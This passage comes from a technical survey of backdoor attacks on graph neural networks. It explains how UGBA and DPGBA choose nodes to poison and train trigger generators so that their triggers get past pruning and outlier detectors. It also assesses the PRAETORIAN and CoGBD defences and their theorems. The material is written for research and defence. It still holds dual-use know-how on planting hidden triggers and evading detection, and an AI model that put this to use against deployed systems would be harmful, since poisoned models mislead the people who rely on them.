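UGBA tries to reduce both the number of poisoned nodes and their visibility. It first chooses which nodes to poison, looking for ones that each represent a different part of the graph. Dai and colleagues theorize that a trigger that works on typical nodes will work on most others. Earlier attacks picked nodes at random, which can put several poisoned labels on nearly identical nodes.

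They train a GCN on the graph's true labels and use it to compute an embedding for every unlabelled node. For each class except the target, they sort the embeddings into clusters with K-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. Every node $v$ then gets a score:

$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - c \rVert + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the node's embedding, $c$ the centre of its cluster, $\deg(v)$ its number of neighbours and $\lambda$ a weight. A small distance means the node is typical. If a node has few neighbours, its false label will have little effect on predictions for the nodes around it, which keeps clean accuracy high. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a node at distance 0.5 with 40 neighbours scores 0.9, and a node at distance 0.8 with 3 neighbours scores 0.83. The second node is the better choice because its score is lower, even though it is less typical.

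Both qualities lower a node's score, but the paper's method section and algorithm both select the nodes with the highest scores, which would be well-connected outliers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), of which Dai is also the first author, describes UGBA as choosing nodes at the cluster centres, so the wording is almost certainly a mistake. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the text alone could still select the wrong nodes.

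The attacker can poison only 160 nodes on OGB-arxiv, about four for each of the 39 non-target classes, and 10 on Cora.

### UGBA: a trigger that resembles its victim

The generator is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary fully connected network, with two layers. It reads the victim node's features $x_v$ and outputs the features and the adjacency matrix of the trigger:

$$h = \mathrm{MLP}(x_v), \qquad X_v = W_f\,h, \qquad A_v = W_a\,h$$

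$W_f$ and $W_a$ are learned. UGBA rounds the continuous entries of $A_v$ to 0 or 1, because an edge is either present or absent. Like GTA's released code, it uses a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. A single edge connects the trigger to the victim node.

Unlike GTA's published generator, which also uses the surroundings of the region it replaces, UGBA's uses only the victim's features. Two victims with the same features therefore get the same trigger, even if one has two neighbours and the other has ten. This means UGBA can't adjust a trigger for dilution by a victim's neighbours, which was the clearest theoretical reason to adapt triggers. But the attacker needs to know only the victim's features, and producing a trigger takes about 0.0017 seconds.

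The adaptation serves a different purpose here. UGBA penalises every trigger edge, including the one to the victim, whose two ends are less similar than a threshold $T$:

$$L_c = \sum_{v}\ \sum_{(j,k)} \max\big(0,\ T - \mathrm{sim}(j,k)\big)$$

The inner sum covers the edges of the trigger made for node $v$. With $T = 0.8$, edges with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.75 contribute 0, 0.2 and 0.05.

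A shared trigger would often fail to meet this condition. Features on Cora record which words a paper contains, so papers with no words in common have orthogonal feature vectors. The squared similarities between a single trigger node and several such vectors can't add up to more than 1. At Dai and colleagues' setting for Cora, $T = 0.5$, each squared similarity must be at least 0.25, so one trigger node can meet the condition for at most four such papers. A generator can make a new trigger node for each paper. This is a better argument for adaptive triggers than any gain in raw success rate, although it is weaker on OGB-arxiv, where nine in ten edges join nodes with a similarity above about 0.8 and a trigger close to the average node might meet the condition in many places.

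The constraint still lets the generator make strong triggers in two ways. First, cosine similarity ignores length, so features five times as large as the victim's satisfy the constraint if they point in nearly the same direction, and they shift the average much more. Second, the constraint applies to each edge separately. With $T = 0.8$, the first trigger node can be up to 37 degrees from the victim and the second another 37 degrees from the first, so the second node's similarity to the victim can be as low as 0.28. The second node still influences the victim in a two-layer GNN. This may be why adding it helps so much. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's success rate was 83.0% with one trigger node, 98.9% with two, and no higher with three to five. A single trigger node has no internal edges, so most of the attack's power must come from features.

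A trigger that passes the pruning test can still be detected. The over-similarity defence of Liu and colleagues and the feature-based defence in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) are later detectors designed with attacks like UGBA in mind.

### The bi-level loop

GTA's printed lower problem contains no signal that ties triggers to the target class. UGBA's does. The surrogate, with weights $\theta$, trains on the labelled nodes $V_L$ and the poisoned nodes $V_P$ together:

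$$\theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{v \in V_L} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(v),\, y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(v \oplus g_v),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $v \oplus g_v$ is node $v$ with its trigger attached. The first sum teaches the surrogate its ordinary task, and the second implants the backdoor, just as the poisoned graph will do in the victim's model. The generator's weights $\omega$ solve the upper problem:

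$$\min_\omega \sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta^*(\omega)}(v \oplus g_v),\, y_t\big) + \beta L_c$$

This sum runs over all nodes $V$ of the training graph, not just the poisoned ones, because the attacker wants triggers that work on nodes that join the graph later. The weight $\beta$ sets how much similarity matters.

In practice, the attacker trains the surrogate for five steps with the generator fixed, then the generator for one step with the surrogate fixed, and repeats this until neither improves. Dai and colleagues leave out the look-ahead part of the gradient. The triggers' effect on the surrogate's training still reaches the generator a few steps late, because the surrogate keeps retraining on the latest triggers. At the end, the attacker attaches a trigger to each chosen node, gives the node the target label and releases the graph. Running 200 rounds took 42 seconds on OGB-arxiv,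 compared with 38 seconds for GTA.

### Results across architectures

The main experiments cover four graphs. Each result below is an average over five runs on each of three victim architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT).

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | GTA | GTA, Prune | UGBA | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
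| Flickr | 80 | 88.6% | 0% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.0% | 0.01% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

Pruning makes GTA largely ineffective but barely reduces UGBA's attack success. GTA's remaining success on Cora and Pubmed probably doesn't come from the attack, since the fixed triggers end up at similar levels there and a clean model would put some nodes in the target class anyway. UGBA lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points on OGB-arxiv and by less on the other graphs.

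UGBA's lead is less solid without a defence. The results for each architecture show where that lead comes from, with GTA's success rate listed first in each cell and UGBA's second.

| Graph | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9% / 98.8% | 99.5% / 92.7% | 72.3% / 99.3% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% / 96.3% | 92.7% / 96.0% | 91.2% / 100% |
| Flickr | 99.9% / 96.9% | 99.7% / 98.9% | 66.2% / 96.5% |
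| OGB-arxiv | 75.2% / 98.8% | 55.5% / 91.0% | 94.3% / 100% |

On Cora and Flickr, GTA does as well as UGBA or better against two of the three architectures. UGBA's higher average comes entirely from GAT, where GTA's results were erratic, with standard deviations of 28 and 35 points over five runs. (The separate figures for Pubmed average 92.2% for GTA and 97.4% for UGBA, about five points more than the combined table gives for each, so the gap between them is unaffected.)

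UGBA has a large lead against more than one architecture only on OGB-arxiv. Dai and colleagues say that UGBA does best on large graphs, but Flickr has 89,250 nodes, with a similar share poisoned, and GTA already works well there against a GCN or GraphSAGE. The number of classes may matter more. OGB-arxiv has 40 classes and Flickr has seven, and 160 nodes picked at random from 40 classes will include very few from some of them.

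The attack transfers well from its GCN surrogate, with a success rate of at least 91% on every other victim when there is no defence. On OGB-arxiv, both it and GTA did better against GAT than against a GCN, GTA by 19 points, so a victim of the surrogate's own type is not always the easiest to attack. All three victims use standard supervised learning, however, and *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* argues that attacks with adaptive generators depend too much on the training method and transfer poorly when it changes.

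UGBA also succeeded against two architectures designed to withstand attacks. RobustGCN represents each node as a probability distribution so that it can tolerate some interference, and GNNGuard gives more weight to edges between similar nodes and prunes the rest. UGBA's success rate against them was at least 99% on Flickr and 95% on OGB-arxiv. GNNGuard's failure is unsurprising, because the edges in UGBA's triggers connect similar nodes.

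For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran two attacks that only inject nodes at test time, without poisoning the training data. These had success rates between 42% and 79% against the same defended models. Test-time changes alone can therefore often fool models on these graphs. UGBA's triggers are trained directly to fool a surrogate model, so they may owe some of their success to the same effect. Dai and colleagues don't report testing them on a clean model.

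### Separating selection from generation

Dai and colleagues removed parts of UGBA to see what each contributes, testing on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. When they replaced the selected nodes with random ones, the success rate was lower and varied much more between runs, with or without a defence. When they switched off the similarity penalty, the Prune+LD defence stopped most of the attack.

The generator's contribution remains unmeasured. The 24-point gap between UGBA and GTA against a GCN on OGB-arxiv reflects differences in node selection, generator and loss, but the paper attributes all of it to selection. The version of UGBA without selection or penalty is the closest match to GTA, so comparing those two would show the combined effect of the new generator and loss. The study also did not test UGBA's selected nodes with a fixed trigger or an optimised shared one, which would show whether adaptation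 adds anything once the nodes are well chosen.

On Pubmed, UGBA succeeded on 96% of nodes and GBAST, a 2021 attack that poisons the best-connected nodes, succeeded on 55%. Dai and colleagues take this as support for UGBA's clustering, but the two attacks also use different triggers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering either.

Later work also selects which nodes to poison, but by a different criterion. *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, from 2025, poisons nodes that already belong to the target class, so the attacker has no false labels to hide. Like UGBA, the attack favours nodes with few neighbours, but it selects ones that the model classifies with low confidence instead of typical ones.

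### What happened with larger budgets and changing graphs

In 2025, *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* tested the same attacks on Cora, Pubmed and Flickr with larger budgets. The budget here is the number of nodes and edges the attacker adds, as a share of those in the training graph. Each figure is an average over three architectures.

| Budget | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 35.2% | 81.6% | 88.7% | 93.8% |
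| SBA-Gen | 31.5% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| GTA | 83.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% | 81.6% |
| UGBA | 85.0% | 94.3% | 96.2% | 95.3% |

The fixed triggers overtake GTA at 3% and come within about a point of UGBA at 10%. In the 2023 study on OGB-arxiv, GTA's lead had also shrunk by the time 2,400 nodes were poisoned, but GTA stayed ahead at every budget and kept improving. It is unexplained why GTA does not improve with more poisoned nodes here. On these three graphs, an attacker who can poison many nodes and faces no defence gains little from either generator.

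UGBA also becomes less effective when the attacker wants more than one target class. *Attack by Yourself* (2024) measured its success rate on Flickr at 99.7% with one target class, 65.5% with three and 24.7% with all seven, where random guessing would give 14%. This is possibly because each trigger must resemble the node it is attached to, which limits how much the generator can vary triggers between target classes.

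The 2025 study also tested the attacks on heterogeneous graphs, which contain several kinds of node, such as papers, authors and subjects. UGBA succeeded on 31% to 42% of victims, depending on the budget, while SBA-Gen succeeded on 63% to 81%. UGBA's low figures may partly reflect how the researchers adapted it, since they had to add nodes of other kinds to every trigger and were presenting a rival attack.

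They also changed the features of the victims and their neighbours after the attacker had prepared the triggers, as happens when users edit their profiles. The success rates of GTA and UGBA fell substantially, while those of the fixed triggers fell very little. An adaptive trigger fits the victim as it was when the attacker ran the generator, so it may no longer match by the time the attacker has created accounts and linked them.

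## Triggers that resemble the training data: DPGBA and the defences of 2026

UGBA's cosine-similarity constraint lets its triggers survive edge pruning but does not limit the length of their feature vectors. Suppose a victim has the features (1, 0) and the feature vectors of real nodes have lengths between 0.8 and 1.2. A trigger node with the features (4, 1) has a similarity of 0.97 to the victim, so pruning keeps the edge between them, but its feature vector has a length of 4.1, far longer than any real node's.

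*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) raises this objection and introduces the Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack (DPGBA), whose triggers must also look ordinary among the nodes of the whole graph. Two papers from May 2026 argue that such triggers can still be detected, and one of them claims that an attacker cannot achieve both a high success rate and good concealment.

### An outlier test on the earlier triggers

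The DPGBA paper first plots the features of Pubmed's nodes in two dimensions, where the triggers of GTA and UGBA lie far from the clean nodes. It then tests a standard outlier detector, DOMINANT, as a defence. DOMINANT is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and connections into a short vector and rebuilds them from it. Most of its training nodes are genuine, so it rebuilds ordinary nodes well and unusual ones badly. The defender deletes the 3% of nodes with the highest reconstruction error before training the GNN, then applies the same detector and threshold to test nodes and their triggers.

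With 40 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, this lowered GTA's attack success rate from 86.6% to 0% and UGBA's from 92.3% to 0%. Accuracy hardly changed. The random triggers of SBA-Samp passed the test, but their success rate was only about 30% with or without it. The 3% limit favours the defender, since it allows about 480 deletions in a training graph with only 120 trigger nodes.

The exact zeros probably overstate the defence, since even a clean model puts some nodes in the target class. The evaluation may remove victims along with their triggers, or count each detected trigger as a failed attack. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports attack success rates of 40% for GTA and 23% for UGBA after outlier detection on the same graph, though with four times as many poisoned nodes.

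According to *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, a victim model learns to associate an unusual pattern with the target class more easily than an ordinary one, so a generator trained only for attack success produces outliers. An attack that avoids outliers must therefore make the trigger look ordinary while ensuring that the model still learns it.

### Training the generator against a discriminator

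DPGBA uses the same kind of generator as UGBA. To make the features realistic, the attacker also trains a discriminator $f_d$, a network that estimates the probability that a node is real. This is the method of generative adversarial networks, which researchers developed for producing realistic images. Both networks use the quantity

$$L_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

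where $V_s$ is a set of real nodes and $g$ runs over the generated triggers. The attacker updates the discriminator to raise $L_D$ and the generator to lower it. For example, if the discriminator gives a real node a probability of 0.9 and a trigger 0.2, then $L_D = \log 0.9 + \log 0.8 \approx -0.33$. If the generator improves until its trigger gets 0.6, $L_D$ falls to about −1.02. The discriminator then trains on the improved triggers, and the cycle repeats.

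The set $V_s$ leaves out unusual real nodes. If the discriminator learned to accept them, the generator could copy them and its triggers would again be outliers. The attacker therefore trains an autoencoder on the clean graph and keeps only nodes whose reconstruction error is close to the average, for instance within one standard deviation.

The discriminator compares a trigger node with typical nodes from anywhere in the graph, so $L_D$ does not require the trigger to fit the part of the graph where the attacker attaches it. In a citation graph, a trigger node that resembles an ordinary biology paper would pass the discriminator even if it were attached to a paper on graph theory.

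### Keeping an ordinary trigger effective

With the discriminator alone, DPGBA had a lower success rate than GTA and UGBA. The researchers therefore added a second loss, calculated on the embeddings that a surrogate GCN gives to triggered nodes:

$$L_E = -\sum_{i,j} S(\tilde z_i, \tilde z_j) \;-\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in V_t} \log \frac{S(\tilde z_i, z_j)}{S(\tilde z_i, z_j) + \sum_{k \notin V_t} S(\tilde z_i, z_k)}$$

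Here $\tilde z_i$ is the embedding of node $i$ with its trigger attached, $z_j$ is the embedding of an untriggered labelled node, $V_t$ is the set of labelled nodes in the target class, and $S$ is the cosine similarity.

The sum on the left trains the triggers to give different victims similar embeddings. The victim model can learn what those embeddings have in common, so no single trigger node has to be unusual. The triggers have to adapt to each victim because the victims start out different. The sum on the right moves the embeddings towards the target class and away from the others. If a triggered node has a similarity of 0.8 to a target-class node and 0.1 to each of two other nodes, the fraction is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. With similarities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the fraction is 0.3 and the loss rises to 1.20.

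The printed formula can fail because cosine similarities may be negative and the logarithm of a negative fraction is undefined. Losses of this type usually exponentiate the similarities first, and anyone reimplementing the attack would need a similar correction.

The generator's training also gives more weight to nodes on which the attack is less successful. The main classification loss weights each node by $\exp(-p)$, where $p$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class. A node with $p = 0.10$ therefore has a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.39 for a node with $p = 0.95$. The training loop is the same as UGBA's, with extra steps for the discriminator.

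### Results with and without outlier detection

The main experiments used three-node triggers and the same three victim architectures as the UGBA tests, again with five runs on each.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | DPGBA with outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | 160 | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
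| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% | over 90% |

Outlier detection reduced the attack success rates of GTA and UGBA to 0% on all four graphs, while DPGBA's fell by no more than three points on the three smaller ones. Concealing the triggers from this detector barely weakened the attack, since DPGBA was about as successful as UGBA without a defence. Its clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of a clean model's.

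The test favours the attack, however, because the defence is an autoencoder and DPGBA learns from nodes that an autoencoder rates as typical. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* reports that the triggers also pass several other outlier detectors, but those check for unusual nodes as well, whereas the defences of 2026 examine relations between nodes.

### Correlation within a trigger and influence on its neighbours

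*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* presents PRAETORIAN, a defence based on the idea that a trigger can change the prediction for a victim node only if its messages outweigh those of the victim's real neighbours. An attacker can achieve this with a few nodes that each have a large effect, or with several nodes that act together. PRAETORIAN computes one score for each possibility.

The internal-correlation score measures how well a node's surroundings predict its features. The defender trains an autoencoder that hides the features of a tenth of the nodes and learns to fill them in from the rest of the graph. If $x_i$ is the true feature vector of node $i$ and $x'_i$ the prediction, the score is

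$$S_{int}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1 - \cos(x_i, x'_i)\big)^3}$$

A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. A high score is suspicious. This reverses the earlier outlier test, which flagged nodes that were hard to reconstruct. DPGBA's generator computes all three nodes of a trigger from one hidden vector and, according to the PRAETORIAN paper, links them to each other. Two of the nodes may therefore reveal a lot about the third, even if each looks ordinary on its own.

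The external-influence score measures how much a node affects its neighbours' predictions. The defender trains a normal GNN on the poisoned graph, hides the features of one node at a time and runs the model again:

$$S_{ext}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \bar p_j) + \mathrm{JS}(p_j \,\|\, \bar p_j) \Big]$$

Here $p_j$ and $\bar p_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences measure how far apart two probability distributions are. With two classes, if hiding a trigger node lowers the victim's probability for the target class from 90% to 20%, the KL term is 1.15. If hiding an ordinary neighbour lowers it from 90% to 85%, the term is only 0.01.

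The researchers tested each score separately. The table shows the attack success rate that remained.

| Attack and graph | Internal score only | External score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Pubmed | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 54.4% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 3.7% | 88.1% | 2.2% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |

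As expected, the internal score finds DPGBA and the external score misses it, because hiding one node of a tightly connected trigger leaves the other two to activate the backdoor. The opposite happens with GTA on OGB-arxiv. UGBA fits this explanation less well. The researchers group it with GTA as an attack that relies on single trigger nodes, but on OGB-arxiv only the internal score catches it, so the type of attack alone does not determine which score will work.

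### From scores to a cleaned model

PRAETORIAN combines the scores and spreads them along edges, so that a labelled victim receives some of its trigger's score. If the results form two separate groups, it places the cut-off at the largest gap near the top of the ranking. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged, to avoid false alarms on clean graphs. Among the nodes above the cut-off, it keeps only labels that occur at least five times, since a backdoor normally needs repeated examples. It then identifies the target class from the most suspicious labels and finds the triggers by searching around the victims. On average, it found 95% of victims and 91% of trigger nodes, with few false positives.

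Deleting these nodes and retraining only reduced the average success rate over all attacks and graphs from 85% without a defence to 66%. PRAETORIAN therefore adds unlearning, which trains the model to avoid the target class on the detected victims and triggers. This brought the average down to 0.55%.

The researchers attribute the 66% figure to backdoor effects that remain after deletion, and missed nodes may preserve part of the backdoor. But *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* states that even a model trained on a cleaned graph responds to DPGBA's triggers, because they imitate the surroundings of target-class nodes. If so, part of the attack is evasion, which needs no backdoor, and deleting poisoned training data cannot prevent that part.

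### Similarity to the neighbourhood after attachment

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* introduces CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense). It relies on a statistic called feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the average features of its neighbours:

$$H(v) = \mathrm{sim}\Big(x_v,\; \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u\Big)$$

A trigger node's neighbours include other trigger nodes as well as the victim. Suppose all three nodes of a trigger are connected to each other and one of them also has an edge to the victim. That node has three neighbours, so its similarity to the victim has a weight of one third in its mean similarity to its neighbours. If its features have a similarity of 1 to the victim's but only 0.4 to those of each of the other two trigger nodes, the mean is 0.6. The other two have no edge to the victim, so resembling it does not directly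 raise their mean similarity.

This argument applies well to DPGBA but less well to UGBA. The paper says UGBA constrains only the edge to the victim, but in UGBA Dai and colleagues penalise dissimilarity on every edge of the trigger. The measured average cosine similarities reflect the difference.

| Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
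| GTA victims | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| GTA trigger nodes | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| UGBA victims | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| UGBA trigger nodes | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA victims | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DPGBA trigger nodes | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

DPGBA's trigger nodes look like typical nodes in the graph but do not fit their surroundings. UGBA's trigger nodes fit their surroundings almost as well as clean nodes do, but their weakness is the size of their features.

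The gap for UGBA's victims is harder to interpret because the table compares them with all clean nodes, not with the same nodes before the attack. UGBA tends to select victims with few neighbours, and an average over few neighbours is noisy, so these victims may have had low homophily from the start. The averages also don't show how much the groups overlap.

CoGBD does not use the statistic directly. It trains an autoencoder that predicts both a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, then computes the error

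$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m_i - \hat m_i\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x_i - \hat m_i\rVert^2$$

where $m_i$ describes the neighbourhood, hats mark predictions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term is large when a node differs from the neighbourhood that the model expects around it. Unlike cosine similarity, these squared errors also register oversized features. Without the last term, DPGBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv rose from 0.06% to 79%, and UGBA's from 3% to 54%.

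The defender treats the 3% of nodes with the highest errors as suspicious, cuts the edges of the unlabelled ones and applies unlearning to the labelled ones. Weights based on $e_i$ are meant to reduce the effect of false alarms, but the printed formula has the wrong sign and gives nodes with large errors the lowest suspicion, the reverse of what the text describes. Implementing it as written would protect the poisoned labels.

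### Success rates and accuracy under the two defences

Each cell in the table gives the value without the defence, then with it. The accuracy without the defence comes from a model trained on a clean graph.

| Attack and graph | PRAETORIAN: attack success | PRAETORIAN: clean accuracy | CoGBD: attack success | CoGBD: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 97.9% → 0.4% | 83.6% → 76.9% | 99.8% → 0.0% | 83.9% → 83.5% |
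| GTA, Pubmed | 94.5% → 0.3% | 85.2% → 83.2% | 97.4% → 0.9% | 85.2% → 85.2% |
| GTA, Flickr | 100% → 0.0% | 42.9% → 43.0% | 100% → 0.0% | 45.1% → 45.4% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 93.7% → 0.0% | 65.1% → 65.7% | 92.7% → 0.0% | 65.2% → 65.1% |
| UGBA, Cora | 94.1% → 0.9% | 83.6% → 81.9% | 99.6% → 0.0% | 83.9% → 84.3% |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 91.8% → 3.7% | 85.2% → 84.5% | 99.5% → 1.1% | 85.2% → 84.3% |
| UGBA, Flickr | 100% → 0.0% | 44.6% → 42.9% | 98.8% → 0.0% | 45.1% → 44.4% |
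| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 99.0% → 0.1% | 65.1% → 65.9% | 99.1% → 2.9% | 65.2% → 65.4% |
| DPGBA, Cora | 94.4% → 0.2% | 83.7% → 81.9% | 96.6% → 0.0% | 83.9% → 84.7% |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 95.2% → 2.2% | 85.2% → 84.1% | 99.0% → 0.0% | 85.2% → 85.5% |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 91.7% → 0.0% | 43.5% → 43.6% | 100% → 0.0% | 45.1% → 43.2% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 92.3% → 0.0% | 64.9% → 66.1% | 96.8% → 0.1% | 65.2% → 66.0% |

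Both defences nearly eliminate all three attacks and usually lower accuracy by less than two points. The main exception is GTA on Cora, where PRAETORIAN's model is 6.7 points less accurate than a clean one. The attack caused most of that loss, since the undefended model was only 75.9% accurate.

The unlearning step probably explains why so many success rates are close to zero, even though a clean model would put at least a few nodes in the target class by mistake. CoGBD's results are consistent with this. When CoGBD flagged only 1% of nodes on OGB-arxiv, it found 18% of DPGBA's trigger nodes and 53% of its victims, yet the attack's success rate was 0.00%.

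*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* do not test each other's defences, and their results for older defences differ sharply. For DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, pruning edges between dissimilar nodes leaves an attack success rate of 91% in the first paper and 0.2% in the second. On Cora, GNNGuard leaves 18% in the first and 89% in the second. On Pubmed, RIGBD, a 2025 defence that drops edges at random and looks for unstable predictions, leaves 96% in the first and 2% in the second.

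Some of this comes from the set-up. The PRAETORIAN researchers applied pruning and outlier detection only during training, so triggers reached the finished model unfiltered. Outlier detection left GTA at 95% on Pubmed, where the DPGBA researchers, who also filtered the test data, had measured 0%. The number of poisoned nodes matters too. CoGBD's tests used four times as many on Cora and Pubmed, and the PRAETORIAN researchers found that RIGBD's result for UGBA changed from 0.4% to 92% when they reduced the number of poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and loosened a similarity threshold. A defence's rank in one of these papers is therefore a poor predictor of its rank under other conditions.

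### What the two theorems establish

Each paper offers a theorem to show that an effective trigger must disturb its statistic. PRAETORIAN's splits a trigger's total effect on the victim's class scores, $\Delta$, into external influence $EI$, the sum of what each component does alone, and internal correlation $IC$, everything that appears only in combination. Suppose two trigger nodes raise the target score by 0.2 and 0.3 separately but by 3.0 together. Then $EI = 0.5$ and $IC = 2.5$. The theorem reads:

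$$\text{if } \lVert \Delta \rVert \ge \Theta, \quad\text{then}\quad \lVert EI \rVert \ge \tfrac12\Theta \ \text{ or }\ \lVert IC \rVert \ge \tfrac12\Theta$$

This is true of any quantity split in two, because the parts cannot both be smaller than half of their sum. It doesn't cover clean nodes, whose predictions also depend on their real neighbours, so it doesn't imply that a defender can tell triggers apart from ordinary nodes. The paper also assumes without proof that a successful trigger's effect exceeds a detectable level $\Theta$, but a small effect is enough to change the prediction for a victim close to the boundary between two classes.

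The theorem also concerns quantities that PRAETORIAN does not compute. Computing them exactly would mean covering every subset of the trigger, which takes too long, so PRAETORIAN uses two scores that the researchers describe as proxies. These proxies can fail even where the theorem holds. A one-node trigger has no combinations of nodes, so all of its effect is external influence, yet the defence found only 26% of such triggers in one test. The attacker had poisoned nodes that already belonged to the target class, so hiding the trigger hardly changed their predictions in the training graph, where the defender measures influence.

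CoGBD's theorem states that for any effective attack, backdoored nodes have lower homophily on average than clean ones. The proof uses a simplified linear GNN and treats two cases. For attacks that alter only a victim's own features, it assumes that the direction towards the target class points away from the victim's neighbourhood. For attacks that attach a subgraph, which include GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, it assumes that the trigger lowers the similarity between the victim and its neighbours, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

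An invented example shows that the assumption can fail. A victim has the features (1, 0) and one neighbour with (0.8, 0.6). The model averages the victim with its neighbours and assigns the target class if the second number of the average is at least 0.4. The attacker attaches three copies of the neighbour, which raises that number from 0.3 to 0.48, so the attack succeeds. The average of the neighbours is still (0.8, 0.6), so the victim's homophily has not changed. The example rules out a law that covers every effective attack, but it works only if the victim already has a neighbour that leans towards the target class, and three identical nodes might well have a high internal-correlation score.

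The trade-off between success and concealment is therefore something that researchers have observed in certain attacks, not something that they have proved.

### Attackers who know the defence

The most direct evidence for a trade-off comes from PRAETORIAN's tests on Cora, which combined UGBA's similarity constraint with DPGBA's discriminator. The victims already belonged to the target class. With three trigger nodes and no defence, the success rate was 94.8% with UGBA's constraint alone, 94.3% with DPGBA's discriminator alone and 67.7% with both. With a single trigger node, the rates were 92.2%, 53.7% and 21.6%. An attack can remain effective while evading one kind of test, but evading two at once weakens it even without a defence. The result covers one small graph, and a better-designed loss function might recover some of the difference.

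The researchers also tested an attacker with full knowledge of PRAETORIAN by training DPGBA's generator against the defence model. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 0%. Its initial detection caught only one of the three nodes in each trigger, and it found the other two by spreading that node's score along the edges. The attack still lowered the defended model's accuracy to 68%, about 15 points below a clean model's, so it would have succeeded if the attacker only wanted to make the model unreliable.

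Among attacks that kept accuracy intact, one-node triggers on target-class victims did best against the defence. DPGBA's version kept an 18.1% success rate with ten victims. Adding victims made the triggers easier to find, and the rate fell to 0.4% with 40. The defence requires a suspicious label to occur at least five times, which may help this attacker, because the model is left undefended if the defence finds only three or four of the ten victims.

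Another attack added heavy random noise to the trigger features and used many more nodes. It could get past PRAETORIAN, but on Cora it needed at least 80 victims or very large triggers to reach an 80% success rate, and it lowered accuracy by at least ten points. The paper's abstract presents this trade-off as general. On Pubmed, however, the same attack reached 80% with 640 victims or 50-node triggers, and the reported loss of accuracy was only "at least 2%", a drop most users would not notice. The researchers argue that simply counting each node's edges would expose such large triggers, but this extra defence would raise false alarms of its own, since real graphs also contain well-connected nodes.

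CoGBD has not faced a comparable test. The CoGBD paper varied the number of victims on OGB-arxiv from 113 to 1,017 and the trigger size from one node to five. The attack success rate never exceeded 6.1%, but none of these attackers adjusted the triggers to the defence. According to the paper, a similarity constraint leaves a homophily gap unless the generator also matches each trigger node to its whole neighbourhood after attachment. An attacker could add that requirement to the generator's loss, alongside DPGBA's discriminator to keep the features at a normal size. The results on Cora suggest that this combination would weaken the attack, but they don't show by how much.

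## Backdoors in graph foundation models: GFM-BA

The attacker in the Graph Trojaning Attack chose a target class from the user's task and had labelled examples of it. With a graph foundation model (GFM), nobody knows the user's task when the model is released. A GFM is a GNN, sometimes combined with a language model, pre-trained on graphs from several domains so that users can adapt it to new graphs. Pre-training uses no labels. The model learns, for example, to predict which pairs of nodes have an edge (link prediction) or to give two altered copies of the same graph similar embeddings (contrastive learning). A user then fine-tunes the model or trains a prompt, a small set of extra values that adapts the model without changing the encoder's weights.

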